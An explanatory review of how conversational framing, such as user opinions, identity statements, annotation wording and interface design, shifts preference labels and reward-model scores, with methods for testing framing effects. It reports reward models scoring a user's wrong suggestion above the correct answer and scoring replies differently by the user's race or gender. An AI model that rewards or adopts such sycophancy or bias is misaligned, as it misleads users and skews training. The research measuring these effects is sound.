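# How conversational framing changes preference labels, reward models and the assistants trained on them

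## What a reward model scores and what counts as framing

A reward model gives an assistant's reply a single score. Developers fit it to people's choices between replies, then use it to train chat assistants to write replies that score well. They want the score to reflect how good the reply is, but it can also depend on other things, such as the question put to the people who made the choices, how much of the conversation they saw, or what the user says about themselves. A frame is anything about how a reply is presented that leaves its content unchanged. A framing effect is a change in rating caused by a change of frame that should make no difference.

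Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and a reward model scores the reply "Canberra" above "Sydney". If the user adds "I think it's Sydney", "Canberra" is still correct and should still score higher, but quite often the correct answer in such cases scores lower. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five reward models with questions from four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. For each model, it kept only the questions on which the model scored the right answer highest when the user suggested nothing. When the user's message included a wrong suggestion, the models scored that suggestion above the right answer on 24% to 63% of those questions, depending on the model. This is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

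A reply's score can depend on who the user is as well as on what the user believes. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender of the person described, on requests where neither should affect the answer. Each reply was scored under both versions of the prompt, with its wording unchanged. Replies scored about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt described a white person than when it described a black person, and the gap between men and women was nearly the same size. The white version got the higher score in 69% of comparisons and the male version in 74%.

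Both measurements test only the reward model. They don't show whether human annotators' judgments would have shifted in the same way, or what an assistant would learn from the scores.

### From people's choices to a trained assistant

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model, which researchers call the policy, against the reward model's scores.

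The preferences come from comparisons in which the policy, or a closely related model, writes two or more replies to the same conversation and an annotator picks the better one. Two replies and a label marking the preferred one make up a preference pair. The label is only relative, since the annotator picks a reply even though both may be wrong. Developers accept this because, as Lambert notes, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

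The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number, the score. The text includes both the conversation and the reply, so a remark in the user's message can change the score just as the words of the reply can. Including the conversation is useful because nobody can judge an answer without knowing the question, but it also allows irrelevant remarks to affect the score.

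To fit the scores, developers need a rule that connects them to people's choices. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one reply beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a conversation *x* and replies *A* and *B*, with *r* for the score:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A)\,-\,r(x,B))}}$$

If *A* scores 2 and *B* scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives *A* a 73% chance of being chosen. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. In this example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the annotator chose *A* and 1.31 if the annotator chose *B*.

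Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%. Adding ten points to the score of every reply in a conversation would change no prediction, so the training data cannot determine the overall level of the scores. Demir and colleagues conclude that scores under two different prompts need not share a scale. This makes their own figure of 0.24 harder to interpret. A gap of that size between two replies to the same prompt would mean that the higher-scoring reply had a 56% chance of being preferred, but a gap between scores under different prompts cannot be read this way. It therefore matters whether a new frame moves the scores of all replies by the same amount (a level shift) or changes the differences between them (a ranking change).

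Developers can use a fitted reward model to select replies or to change the policy. The simplest selection method is best-of-N, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes as drawing N candidate replies from a fixed policy at inference time, scoring them all, and returning the one with the highest score.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does change the policy. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of replies (16 in Demir and colleagues' experiments). GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 1, 2 and 3 have the same effect as rewards of 11, 12 and 13. Training then makes the above-average replies more likely and the below-average ones less likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Like best-of-N, GRPO therefore compares only replies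 to the same prompt.

Developers can also prompt a general language model to rate or compare the replies instead of using a dedicated reward model. This language-model judge also receives the conversation as input, so framing may also affect its judgments.

### What a preference record contains

A model reads a conversation of several turns as one string of text. In the usual format, as Lambert describes it, each message has a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for what the person typed, and "assistant" for the model's replies. Special markers show where each message starts and stops. After the last message, a marker opens the assistant's next turn, and the candidate reply goes there. A multi-turn preference record therefore consists of one history, two different replies to it, and a label.

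Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, collected records of this sort for Sparrow, an early dialogue agent from DeepMind. Raters saw an unfinished dialogue with several possible continuations and chose the one they thought best, which became part of the dialogue for the next turn. A model also wrote candidate messages for the user's side, and raters chose between those too. In Anthropic's early assistant work, by contrast, people wrote the user's messages. In both cases, the early choices determine the conversation history that people see when they judge later replies.

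Developers often split one long conversation into several training items. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on the language model of that name, describes splitting a conversation with *n* assistant messages into *n* items, each with the full history up to one of those messages. Three assistant replies give three items, whose histories contain one, three and five messages if the user speaks first. Anything the user says in the first message therefore appears in every item. If the user opens by mentioning that they are a nurse, all three items include that statement. Lambert warns that splitting conversations this way can bias the training data if it isn't done carefully.

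In these records, the two replies nearly always share a history. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that the widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of longer conversations that differ only in the last turn. This is practical because comparing two long conversations takes an annotator much more time. But it limits the study of framing, because a record shows which of two replies someone preferred after a given history, but not how that person would have rated the same reply after a different history.

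Li and colleagues built pairs of conversations that diverge over several turns. They had one language model play both user and assistant, and in one branch they gave the assistant an instruction that made its replies worse. They added about 31,000 of these pairs to about 73,000 ordinary ones to teach a reward model to judge whole conversations, and the pairs helped. However, the pairs can't show how the conversation history alone affects the score, because the replies differ too.

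A reward model can still learn about frames from ordinary records, but only indirectly. If users voiced an opinion in thousands of separate conversations and annotators tended to pick the reply that agreed, the model will tend to score agreeing replies higher in new conversations. The data don't include a direct check on this pattern, in which the reply stays fixed, the user's opinion changes, and someone records whether the rating should have changed.

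### Three kinds of frame

Frames differ in how the annotator is asked, which conversation is shown and how much of it, and how the speakers are described.

The framing of a comparison includes the answers an annotator can choose from. Lambert compares two scales for choosing between replies, a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no midpoint. An annotator who finds two replies equally good can call it a tie on the first scale but has to favor one on the second. The early project that used the eight-point scale reduced every answer to a win for one reply before training, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one.

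What the annotator reads can matter even more. In a sample conversation from Glaese and colleagues, the user asks "What do they do up there?", where "they" are the astronauts on the International Space Station. An annotator who sees the whole dialogue can tell that a reply about astronauts is on topic, but the same reply looks like a guess to one who sees only the last question. One can also vary which history appears, for instance by placing an unrelated exchange about recipes before the question.

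*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) gives a very simple example of describing the speaker. It puts a short sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of otherwise identical replies and checks whether the reward model's preferences shift. The paper acknowledges that users do not usually phrase things this way and that developers do not collect preference data like this. The artificial set-up is useful because very little else changes. Descriptions can also concern the user, as in the race and gender test above, and they can cover beliefs as well as identity. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* uses "stance" to mean the position, belief or sentiment that a user's message reveals.

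These kinds sometimes overlap. A user who writes "I'm a nurse" both adds to the history and describes a speaker. It makes sense to classify the remark as a description of a speaker, because the user's identity varies while the annotator reads the same amount of the conversation.

### When the rating ought to change

A reply's rating should sometimes change with the conversation around it. A reply that explains vaccines in terms of dendritic cells and antigen presentation may be excellent for an immunology student, but it is a poor reply to someone who has just said that they know no biology, and a reward model should score it lower in that case. Likewise, in the space station example, the rater who sees the full dialogue has information that the other rater lacks and should reach a different verdict.

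So before scoring anything, a tester has to decide whether a given change of frame should matter. Demir and colleagues sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts this way. They call a pair invariant if both versions deserve the same answer, such as a request for cooking instructions from a black or a white user (1,737 pairs). A pair is dependent if a correct answer must differ, as when someone asks for notable female or male filmmakers (379 pairs). It is agnostic if the same answer or different ones would be reasonable, as with advice before a blind date (466 pairs). A language model assigned these labels under a policy written with domain experts, and the researchers concede that the labels rest on contestable judgements about when a person's background is relevant.

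Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, holding that a reply should get the same score whoever the user is. They also hold that replies should adapt to the user, as when a professor reassures an anxious student before turning to the content but engages directly with a confident one. These principles are hard to reconcile. If the anxious student needs reassurance, a reply without it is worse for that student than for the confident one, and a sensible grader would score it lower.

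The experiment by Harry and colleagues is still informative. They had GPT-4o answer 127 questions with no information about the user, and scored the answers with three reward models while varying a description of who was asking. When the person was described as distressed and vulnerable, one model's scores rose by about 0.8 standard deviations and another's fell by about 1.1. The fall might be fair, since GPT-4o had not written for a distressed reader. But as Harry and colleagues say, the two models' scores cannot both be right, because the answers were the same.

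Factual questions are an easier case, but Fein and colleagues still dropped those that a reward model got wrong unaided. They reasoned that it might be reasonable for a model to favor the user's answer if it could not identify the right answer itself. On the remaining questions, the model had already ranked the right answer first and the user had offered an opinion but no evidence, so a switch to the user's wrong answer is very hard to defend.

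## Designing a test in which only the framing changes

To test for framing effects, the tester first decides whether the context should affect the answer. The tester then writes a matched pair (two versions of a conversation that differ only in that context) and picks at least two replies to use unchanged in both. The reward model scores every reply under both versions, and the tester checks whether the gap between the replies' scores changes. The same procedure works with human annotators and language-model judges, though their ratings are noisier.

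### Deciding whether the context is relevant

When a user who says they are 40 asks what dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem to expect, the best reply depends on whether they also mention being a woman or a man. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, told manufacturers to cut the recommended dose for women from 10 mg to 5 mg for ordinary tablets. For men, the label only had to advise doctors to consider the lower dose. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers* on the change, women clear the drug more slowly, so more of it is still in their blood when they drive the next morning. A reward model should therefore rank "5 mg" above "5 or 10 mg, whichever your doctor prefers" when the user is a woman, but not when the user is a man.

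Now the same user asks for help editing a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The quality of an edit doesn't depend on the user's sex, so the better of two edits should win by the same margin either way.

Many cases are less obvious than these, so it helps to use the rule Demir and colleagues applied when they sorted their prompt pairs. Anyone who labels a pair as needing different answers must cite the specific content that would differ. For zolpidem that content is the number of milligrams, while for the letter there is nothing to cite.

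The label depends on the whole question, not just the attribute. According to the FDA, sex does not affect blood levels of zolpidem in elderly patients, so if the user were 80, both versions of the question should get the same answer. Experts can also disagree about a label. *Zolpidem and Gender* (2019), a review of the evidence behind the lower dose, pointed out that no other regulator had taken similar action. A tester who uses this item should record that its label follows US guidance, so that anyone who rejects the guidance can drop the item.

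*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) separates descriptive questions, which facts can settle, from normative ones, which depend on values. For example, it is a descriptive question whether US law requires an employer to accommodate a hijab but not a baseball cap, and a normative one whether anyone should make a greater effort to recruit black management analysts. A tester who includes a normative question has to state the value behind the expected answer.

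They also found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models assumed that a model should treat all groups alike, so a model could do well on them by ignoring group differences. Each of their own eight benchmarks has 1,000 questions where the groups call for different answers and 1,000 where they don't. A framing test also needs both kinds of item, because a reward model that ignored the user would pass every letter-editing pair and fail only on pairs like the zolpidem one.

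Test designers face the same decision about conversation history. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) deleted everything before the last user message and rescored the final reply. The score changed by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations in all seventeen models they tried. The models clearly use the history, but this doesn't show a framing effect, because the deleted messages may have explained what the user wanted. A cleaner test would keep everything relevant to the reply and vary only an irrelevant exchange.

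### Writing the pair and fixing the replies

The safest way to write a pair of messages is to change a few words by hand or by a fixed rule. "I'm a woman" and "I'm a man" have the same number of words and can go in the same place. Comparing "I'm a woman" with no statement at all is riskier, because one message is longer and more personal.

When the attribute runs through a long message, testers often ask a language model to rewrite it, and the model may change other things as well. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with film reviews, which a reward model scored as replies. The researchers put typos into 30% of the words, but only in reviews that began with a vowel. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each review so that it began with the other kind of letter. One misspelled review scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6. GPT-4o had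 also corrected the spelling without being asked, so the two-point difference couldn't be attributed to the first letter alone. When the researchers had it rewrite the rewrite to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6.

To fix this, they compare the two rewrites with each other and leave out the original, since both rewrites have had the same tidying. This works if the unwanted edits are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to the attribute's effect. The researchers edited replies, but a model that rewrites a user's message could just as easily correct its spelling or smooth its tone.

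The replies must make sense under both versions. If one version is about a female patient and the other about a male patient, "Ask her doctor" fits only the first. Demir and colleagues dealt with this by scoring only replies that contained no words their gender or race swap would have changed. In a multi-turn conversation, the assistant's earlier messages must also fit both versions.

A less obvious danger is the limit on how much text a reward model reads. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept only the first 4,096 tokens of each input (a token is a word or piece of a word). Their longest input had 3,746, so they lost nothing. A conversation that exceeded the limit would lose the end of the reply, and a frame that added a sentence would cut off slightly more of it.

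### Why the test needs two replies

It might seem enough to score one reply twice and see whether the number moves. For a reward model fitted to people's choices, that is not enough, because, as mentioned earlier, those choices leave the overall level of its scores open. The training loss shows why. When an annotator reads conversation *x* and picks reply *A* over reply *B*, the penalty is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

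where *σ* is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a score difference into a probability.

Now add some amount *c(x)* to every score in that conversation. It can be any number, and it can differ from one conversation to the next. The new difference is

$$\big[r(x,A) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,B) + c(x)\big] = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

The constant *c(x)* cancels for every pair in the data, so training cannot determine it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that it does not affect accuracy on preference pairs either.

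For a reward model, the two halves of a matched pair are different conversations, *x* and *x′*. If their constants differ, the score of a single reply will move between frames even though the model's preferences haven't changed. Annotators never choose between reply *A* to a woman and reply *A* to a man, so their choices give no basis for comparing the reply's scores across the two frames. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point with poems and computer code. If annotators only compare poems with poems and code with code, their choices give no basis for comparing a poem's score with that of a piece of code.

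A second reply solves the problem. The tester takes the gap between the replies under each frame and subtracts one gap from the other:

$$D = \big[r(x',A) - r(x',B)\big] - \big[r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big]$$

Both constants cancel. If *D* is zero for every pair of replies, the frame has caused at most a level shift; otherwise, it has caused a ranking change.

Developers can train the constant away, but the resulting scores may not form a useful scale. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) wanted to combine several reward models, for example by taking the median of their scores. Such combinations mean little if each model has its own constant, so they added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each preference pair, which pulls each pair's average towards zero. This makes scores comparable across models but not across conversations, because it pulls two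 excellent replies to one question towards the same average as two poor replies to another.

If a reward model instead learns from ratings, such as "helpfulness 3 out of 4", the loss penalizes any gap between score and rating. The ratings therefore fix the overall level of the scores, and a change in one reply's score means the model predicts a different rating. The tester still needs to score a second reply to know whether the model's ranking of the replies has changed.

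### Level shifts and ranking changes

The letter to the landlord is again the example, with two edits, *A* and *B*, that score 2.0 and 1.0 under frame 1. The table shows three possible results under frame 2.

| | Score of *A* | Score of *B* | Gap | Chance that *A* wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Frame 2, level shift | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Frame 2, ranking change, same winner | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
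| Frame 2, ranking change, new winner | 1.2 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.40 |

In the level shift, both scores fall by 0.5, so *D* is zero and *A* is as likely to win as before. In the last row, *D* is −1.4 and the model now favors the worse edit. A tester who scored only *A* would see its score fall by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, and would rank the harmless level shift as more serious than the change in the third row.

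The test needs at least two replies. Four replies give six pairwise score gaps to compare between frames, and the tester can also check whether best-of-N would select the same reply under both.

### When a level shift still matters

A level shift has no effect on best-of-N or GRPO, because both compare replies to a single prompt. It matters when developers compare scores across conversations, for example by keeping replies that score above a fixed threshold.

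*CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a data-curation tool in which a language-model judge scores each reply on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The tool keeps replies whose average score clears a threshold, 0.7 in the example configuration. For preference pairs, the chosen reply must clear the threshold and the rejected one must fall below it, so a pair scoring 0.8 and 0.6 qualifies. If a frame raises both scores by 0.15, both replies clear the threshold, and if it lowers both by 0.15, neither does. The tool drops the pair in either case, even though the gap between the scores is still 0.2. If the frame is something users say about themselves, the training data will contain fewer conversations from the people who say it.

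The same score threshold can keep a very different share of replies on a new dataset, even when nobody has deliberately changed the framing. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30% of the replies in one half of the HelpSteer dataset. For five of six reward models, that threshold kept 26% to 35% of the replies in the other half, but 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2, a later dataset of the same kind.

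Subtracting each conversation's average score before selecting replies can make the selection worse. The same researchers estimated the average from separate replies to each prompt, subtracted it, and kept the top 30% of all replies. People had rated the replies for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the mean rating of the selected replies was 0.07 to 0.33 points lower than without the subtraction, depending on the model. So the averages carry some information about quality, even in models trained only on comparisons, where the loss does not determine what average a new conversation gets.

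In HelpSteer2, differences between prompts also accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, but roughly none of the variation in human ratings. A shift in score level between two frames is therefore worth reporting, but on its own it can't show that the frame lowered the model's estimate of the reply's quality. It is also unclear how much the selection affects the trained policies, because the researchers' judges could not tell apart the results of training on the two differently selected sets.

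### Controls

Suppose the test finds a change in the gap. The frame may have caused it, but so might any edit to the conversation.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question and left the gender alone, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% rate alone is not evidence of a serious gender bias.

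Their experiments were on language models that answer questions, so they don't measure how often reward models behave this way. But the same reasoning applies to reward models. Without a paraphrase control, a tester can't tell whether the model is responding to gender or to wording.

The paraphrase should change about as much text as the frame does, because larger rewordings can flip more answers on their own. When Yang and colleagues asked a model whether patients could manage at home, its answers flipped 6% of the time when a paraphrase changed 5% of the tokens and 14% of the time when it changed 60%. A mismatch therefore makes a one-word frame look harmless beside a heavy paraphrase, or a long frame look harmful beside a light one.

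Some paraphrases change the meaning, which makes the control too strict and can hide a real effect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had one model write paraphrases and another check them, and the checker rated 90% as preserving the task. They got no valid paraphrase for 50 of 519 prompts. Those prompts were much longer than the rest, and half of them were conversations of several turns, so a test on multi-turn data could lose the items that matter most.

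When the frame adds a sentence, the natural control is another sentence of the same length, in the same place, that reveals no identity or opinion. If the frame is "I'm a retired nurse", the control might be "It's raining here again". Choosing neutral text takes some care. Yang and colleagues used "A family member came with me to the appointment" in their medical tests, but one of their questions was whether the patient could manage at home, and family support arguably makes that easier.

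The tester measures how much each item's result changed under the frame, subtracts how much it changed under the control, and tests whether the average difference is above zero. Yang and colleagues used this method to re-examine an earlier study that reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant, and all five involved a more colorful writing style rather than gender. They had just 100 patient descriptions, so they could have missed small effects of gender.

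It also matters which version of the prompt the replies were written for. In Demir and colleagues' data, a policy wrote each reply after seeing one version or the other. Replies written for the white version scored 0.331 points higher under that version than under the black one. Replies written for the black version also scored higher under the white version, but by only 0.153 points. The average of these two increases is the 0.24 that was hard to interpret earlier. The difference between them, about 0.18, is a change in the gap between the two kinds of reply, so it is a ranking change. It would raise a reply's chance of winning an even match from 50% to 54%. For gender, the corresponding difference is 0.29, which would raise the chance to 57%.

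Replies that the policy generated without either version in its context avoid this complication, so they are the right choice for testing whether the frame alone changes the scores. But a test using only these replies would have missed the ranking change just described. A thorough test includes both kinds of reply, with separate results for each.

Judges and human annotators who see two replies side by side may favor whichever comes first, so they need to see both orders under each frame. Eisenstein and colleagues ran their judge on both orders, sampled eight verdicts for each, and took the majority. Most reward models don't need this control because they read one reply at a time. But *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* tests models that read both replies in one text, and its two measures, win-rate deviation and accuracy deviation, depend on comparing the two orders.

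Repeat ratings show how much scores vary when the reply and its framing stay the same. Reward model scores barely vary. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored replies on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, the scores correlated at 0.9996 or higher. Human ratings are noisier. The same researchers estimated the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 rater at between 0.48 and 0.78, depending on the method, where 1 would mean no rating noise. A test with human annotators therefore needs several ratings of each reply under each frame, or ordinary disagreement between raters will look like an effect of framing.

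Repeated sampling of the same prompt can't replace a paraphrase control. In the medical tests, Yang and colleagues found that the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, the effect was no longer significant when compared with the paraphrase control.

It also helps to check that the test can detect an effect. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the answer flipped 87% of the time in the smaller of their two models and 96% in the larger. When they instead made the patient one year older and asked the same question, they found almost no effect. A reward-model test could run the same two checks with the zolpidem pair, where the gap should change, and the letter pair, where it should not.

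### How an average can hide the effect

A reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it prefers the better reply, can stay the same across frames even when the framing changes its scores a great deal.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, each with a right and a wrong reply, the reward model prefers the right reply on 80. The user then adds an opinion to each question, which is correct on 50 and wrong on the other 50.

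| | User offers no opinion | User offers an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 50 questions where the user is correct | 40 right | 48 right |
| 50 questions where the user is mistaken | 40 right | 32 right |
| All 100 | 80 right | 80 right |

Accuracy is 80% both times, but the model has moved towards the user's view on both halves of the test and picks a different reply on at least 16 questions. For a related reason, *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, measures the consistency of rankings across paraphrased prompts separately from accuracy. A model can pick the best reply every time and still rank the others differently when the prompt is paraphrased.

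Averaging the change in the gap does not help if the tester always subtracts the wrong reply's score from the right one's. If the gap grows by 0.6 when the user is correct and shrinks by 0.6 when the user is mistaken, the average change is zero. The fix is to count every change in the direction in which the frame should push. Yang and colleagues do this with a simple regression:

$$\Delta_i = \beta\, d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

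Here Δ is the change in the gap on question *i*, *d* is +1 if the user backs the right reply and −1 if the user backs the wrong one, and ε is noise. β measures the pull towards the user's opinion, and is 0.6 in the invented case.

This method can detect effects that rarely change which answer wins. Yang and colleagues gave a language model 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but it changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. In most cases, the log-odds were too far from zero for a shift that small to change the answer. GRPO uses the scores themselves, so a similar shift in a reward model could affect training even if the same responses still won.

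If the tester doesn't predict which way the scores will move, the average size of the change, ignoring its sign, is the better summary. In Demir and colleagues' race comparison, the average change was 0.24 points when increases and decreases could cancel out, and 0.51 points when signs were ignored. An average that ignores signs is never zero, because any edit moves the scores a little. Whether 0.51 is large therefore depends on how far the same scores would have moved if the swapped word had nothing to do with race.

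## How question wording, source labels and the interface change human choices

Developers who fit a reward model to people's choices usually assume that the labels record preferences the annotators already had. Psychologists have found that people often have "constructed preferences", which they form only when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing. Some people also choose one option over another, then give the other a higher score when they rate both.

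If annotators form their preferences when asked for them, the wording of a question or the layout of a screen could change their labels even if the replies stay the same.

### Ratings that change when the reply does not

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many preference labels do not reflect genuine preferences. They distinguish four types of response and illustrate them with PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chat models and ratings of the replies. They found 44 cases in which one person rated the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

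| Type of response | Example of one person's ratings | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no view but answers anyway | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the annotator forms a view on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
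| Measurement artifact: the rating reflects confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference: the annotator has a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

The counts don't show how common each type is, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings. They also chose each case's type partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which helps explain why they classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

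Multi-turn data poses a further problem, because the researchers matched the prompt, the reply and the model but not the earlier conversation. One person scored the same reply to a thank-you message 100 and then 50. The person may have been careless, or the advice before the thank-you may have been better the first time.

The evidence on wording comes from a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. In 17% of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

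The average ratings were much steadier than the individual ones. Only the reactor pair shows a shift in a common direction, with a mean rating of 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other. In the other two pairs, individual changes largely cancelled out, and the means differed by about one point or less. Nobody rated the same wording twice, so some of the individual changes may be ordinary noise. Also, one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and a pair about Goldman Sachs contains two different questions, one about which degrees its executives commonly hold and the other about where its chief executive went to college.

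Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. They then repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. It is unclear how these counts produce the 18.6% figure.

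The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. But requests on the same theme can differ in severity. Someone who rates a mild request 20 and a severe one 90 varies more than someone who rates both 90, so this measure can class annotators as inconsistent for recognizing the difference. Removing them could make the data worse, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

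In a small survey on wording, 15 people rated two pairs of requests that differed only in phrasing. Ratings shifted by an average of 17.7 points, and the shift was statistically significant for one pair (p = 0.025). Yet only about 13% of participants, which would be two people, moved by 15 points or more on either pair. It is hard to see how so few large shifts could produce an average of 17.7.

In one of these pairs, the user asked either how "a security researcher" would examine an app or how to do so while "studying penetration testing". The wording of the user's request changes, but the rater answers the same question. The survey therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a developer rewrites the annotation question.

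### Changing the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, did rewrite the annotation question, though for a simple computer game. A delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and then compared pairs of short routes. Each of three groups, with nine people in each, saw a different question:

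- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Suppose one route collects coins but leads away from the destination, and another goes straight there without collecting any. The first may earn more points in the part shown, but the second is better play. People asked about immediate outcomes should therefore prefer the first route, while those asked about decision-making should prefer the second.

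The question about immediate outcomes moved people's choices slightly towards the route with more points (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making also moved choices in the intended direction, but the change was not statistically significant. Its effect may have been limited because people already tended to reward good decisions when asked simply which path they preferred.

In a follow-up with ten people per group, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would give more weight to where the vehicle ended up. The question did not significantly increase that weight, but it made people's choices fit the decision-making criterion better (p < 0.05). A developer therefore needs to test a new question on annotators before relying on it, because it may not have the effect its wording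 suggests.

Information on the screen had a stronger effect than the question. In a separate experiment with about 40 people per group, the interface showed one group how many points each route earned and another group how far each route's score fell short of the best possible play. Nobody told participants to use these numbers, but in both groups their choices moved towards the displayed criterion (p < 0.01).

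Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained on these choices. In the original game, both reworded questions led to near-optimal play more often than the neutral question did, provided that the learning method assumed the matching criterion. Results were mixed with the random tunnels. The experiments therefore measure the effect of question wording on both annotators' choices and trained behavior, but only in a game with a handful of annotators.

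The results apply only partly to chat. Participants in the game knew how many points everything was worth, but annotators have no such rules for weighing a friendly tone or an extra detail. The reworded questions also meant different things, so people had good reason to answer them differently, which is strictly a change of criterion rather than a framing effect. This change still matters to developers because a reward model learns to predict answers to whichever question the annotators thought they were answering.

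Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most preference training for language models treats each reply as a single step, so the criteria they compared largely coincide. Conversations with several turns are more like the game. Asking the user to clarify a vague request gives them nothing useful yet, but it may be the best next move. An annotator might reject such a reply if asked about immediate outcomes but choose it if asked about good decision-making. This prediction is plausible, but the path experiments don't test it.

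### Reference scores on the rating form

The rating form can also suggest what number to give. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) had 77 crowdworkers rate replies from three early chatbots for readability and coherence, using any number they liked. About half of the workers saw a reference reply with a score of 100 for each quality.

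People who saw the reference gave ratings closer to 100. This is an example of anchoring, the tendency to stay near the first value one sees. Their ratings were also generally more consistent with one another.

Greater consistency may be an improvement, since a reference reply shows everyone what a good answer looks like. But ratings that all drift towards 100 will also agree more, even if nobody has judged the replies any better. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the form always showed the reference text and its score together. It does expose a weakness in Ghafouri and colleagues' proposal to use consistency as a sign of genuine preference, because showing every annotator the same anchor every time can also make their ratings very consistent.

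How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the ratings. Suppose the anchor pulls every rating a quarter of the way to 100, so that ratings of 40 and 80 become 55 and 85. The same reply is still rated higher, so a preference pair built from these ratings would have the same label. But the gap has fallen from 40 points to 30, so a reward model trained on the ratings themselves would learn a smaller difference.

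### Annotators who do not notice a swap

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators would notice if the interface presented an answer they had not chosen as their own. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch choice blindness, and first demonstrated it with choices between photographs of faces.

Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic. After some choices, a new page showed only one of the two replies, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a justification. On four trials per person, the page showed the reply the person had rejected.

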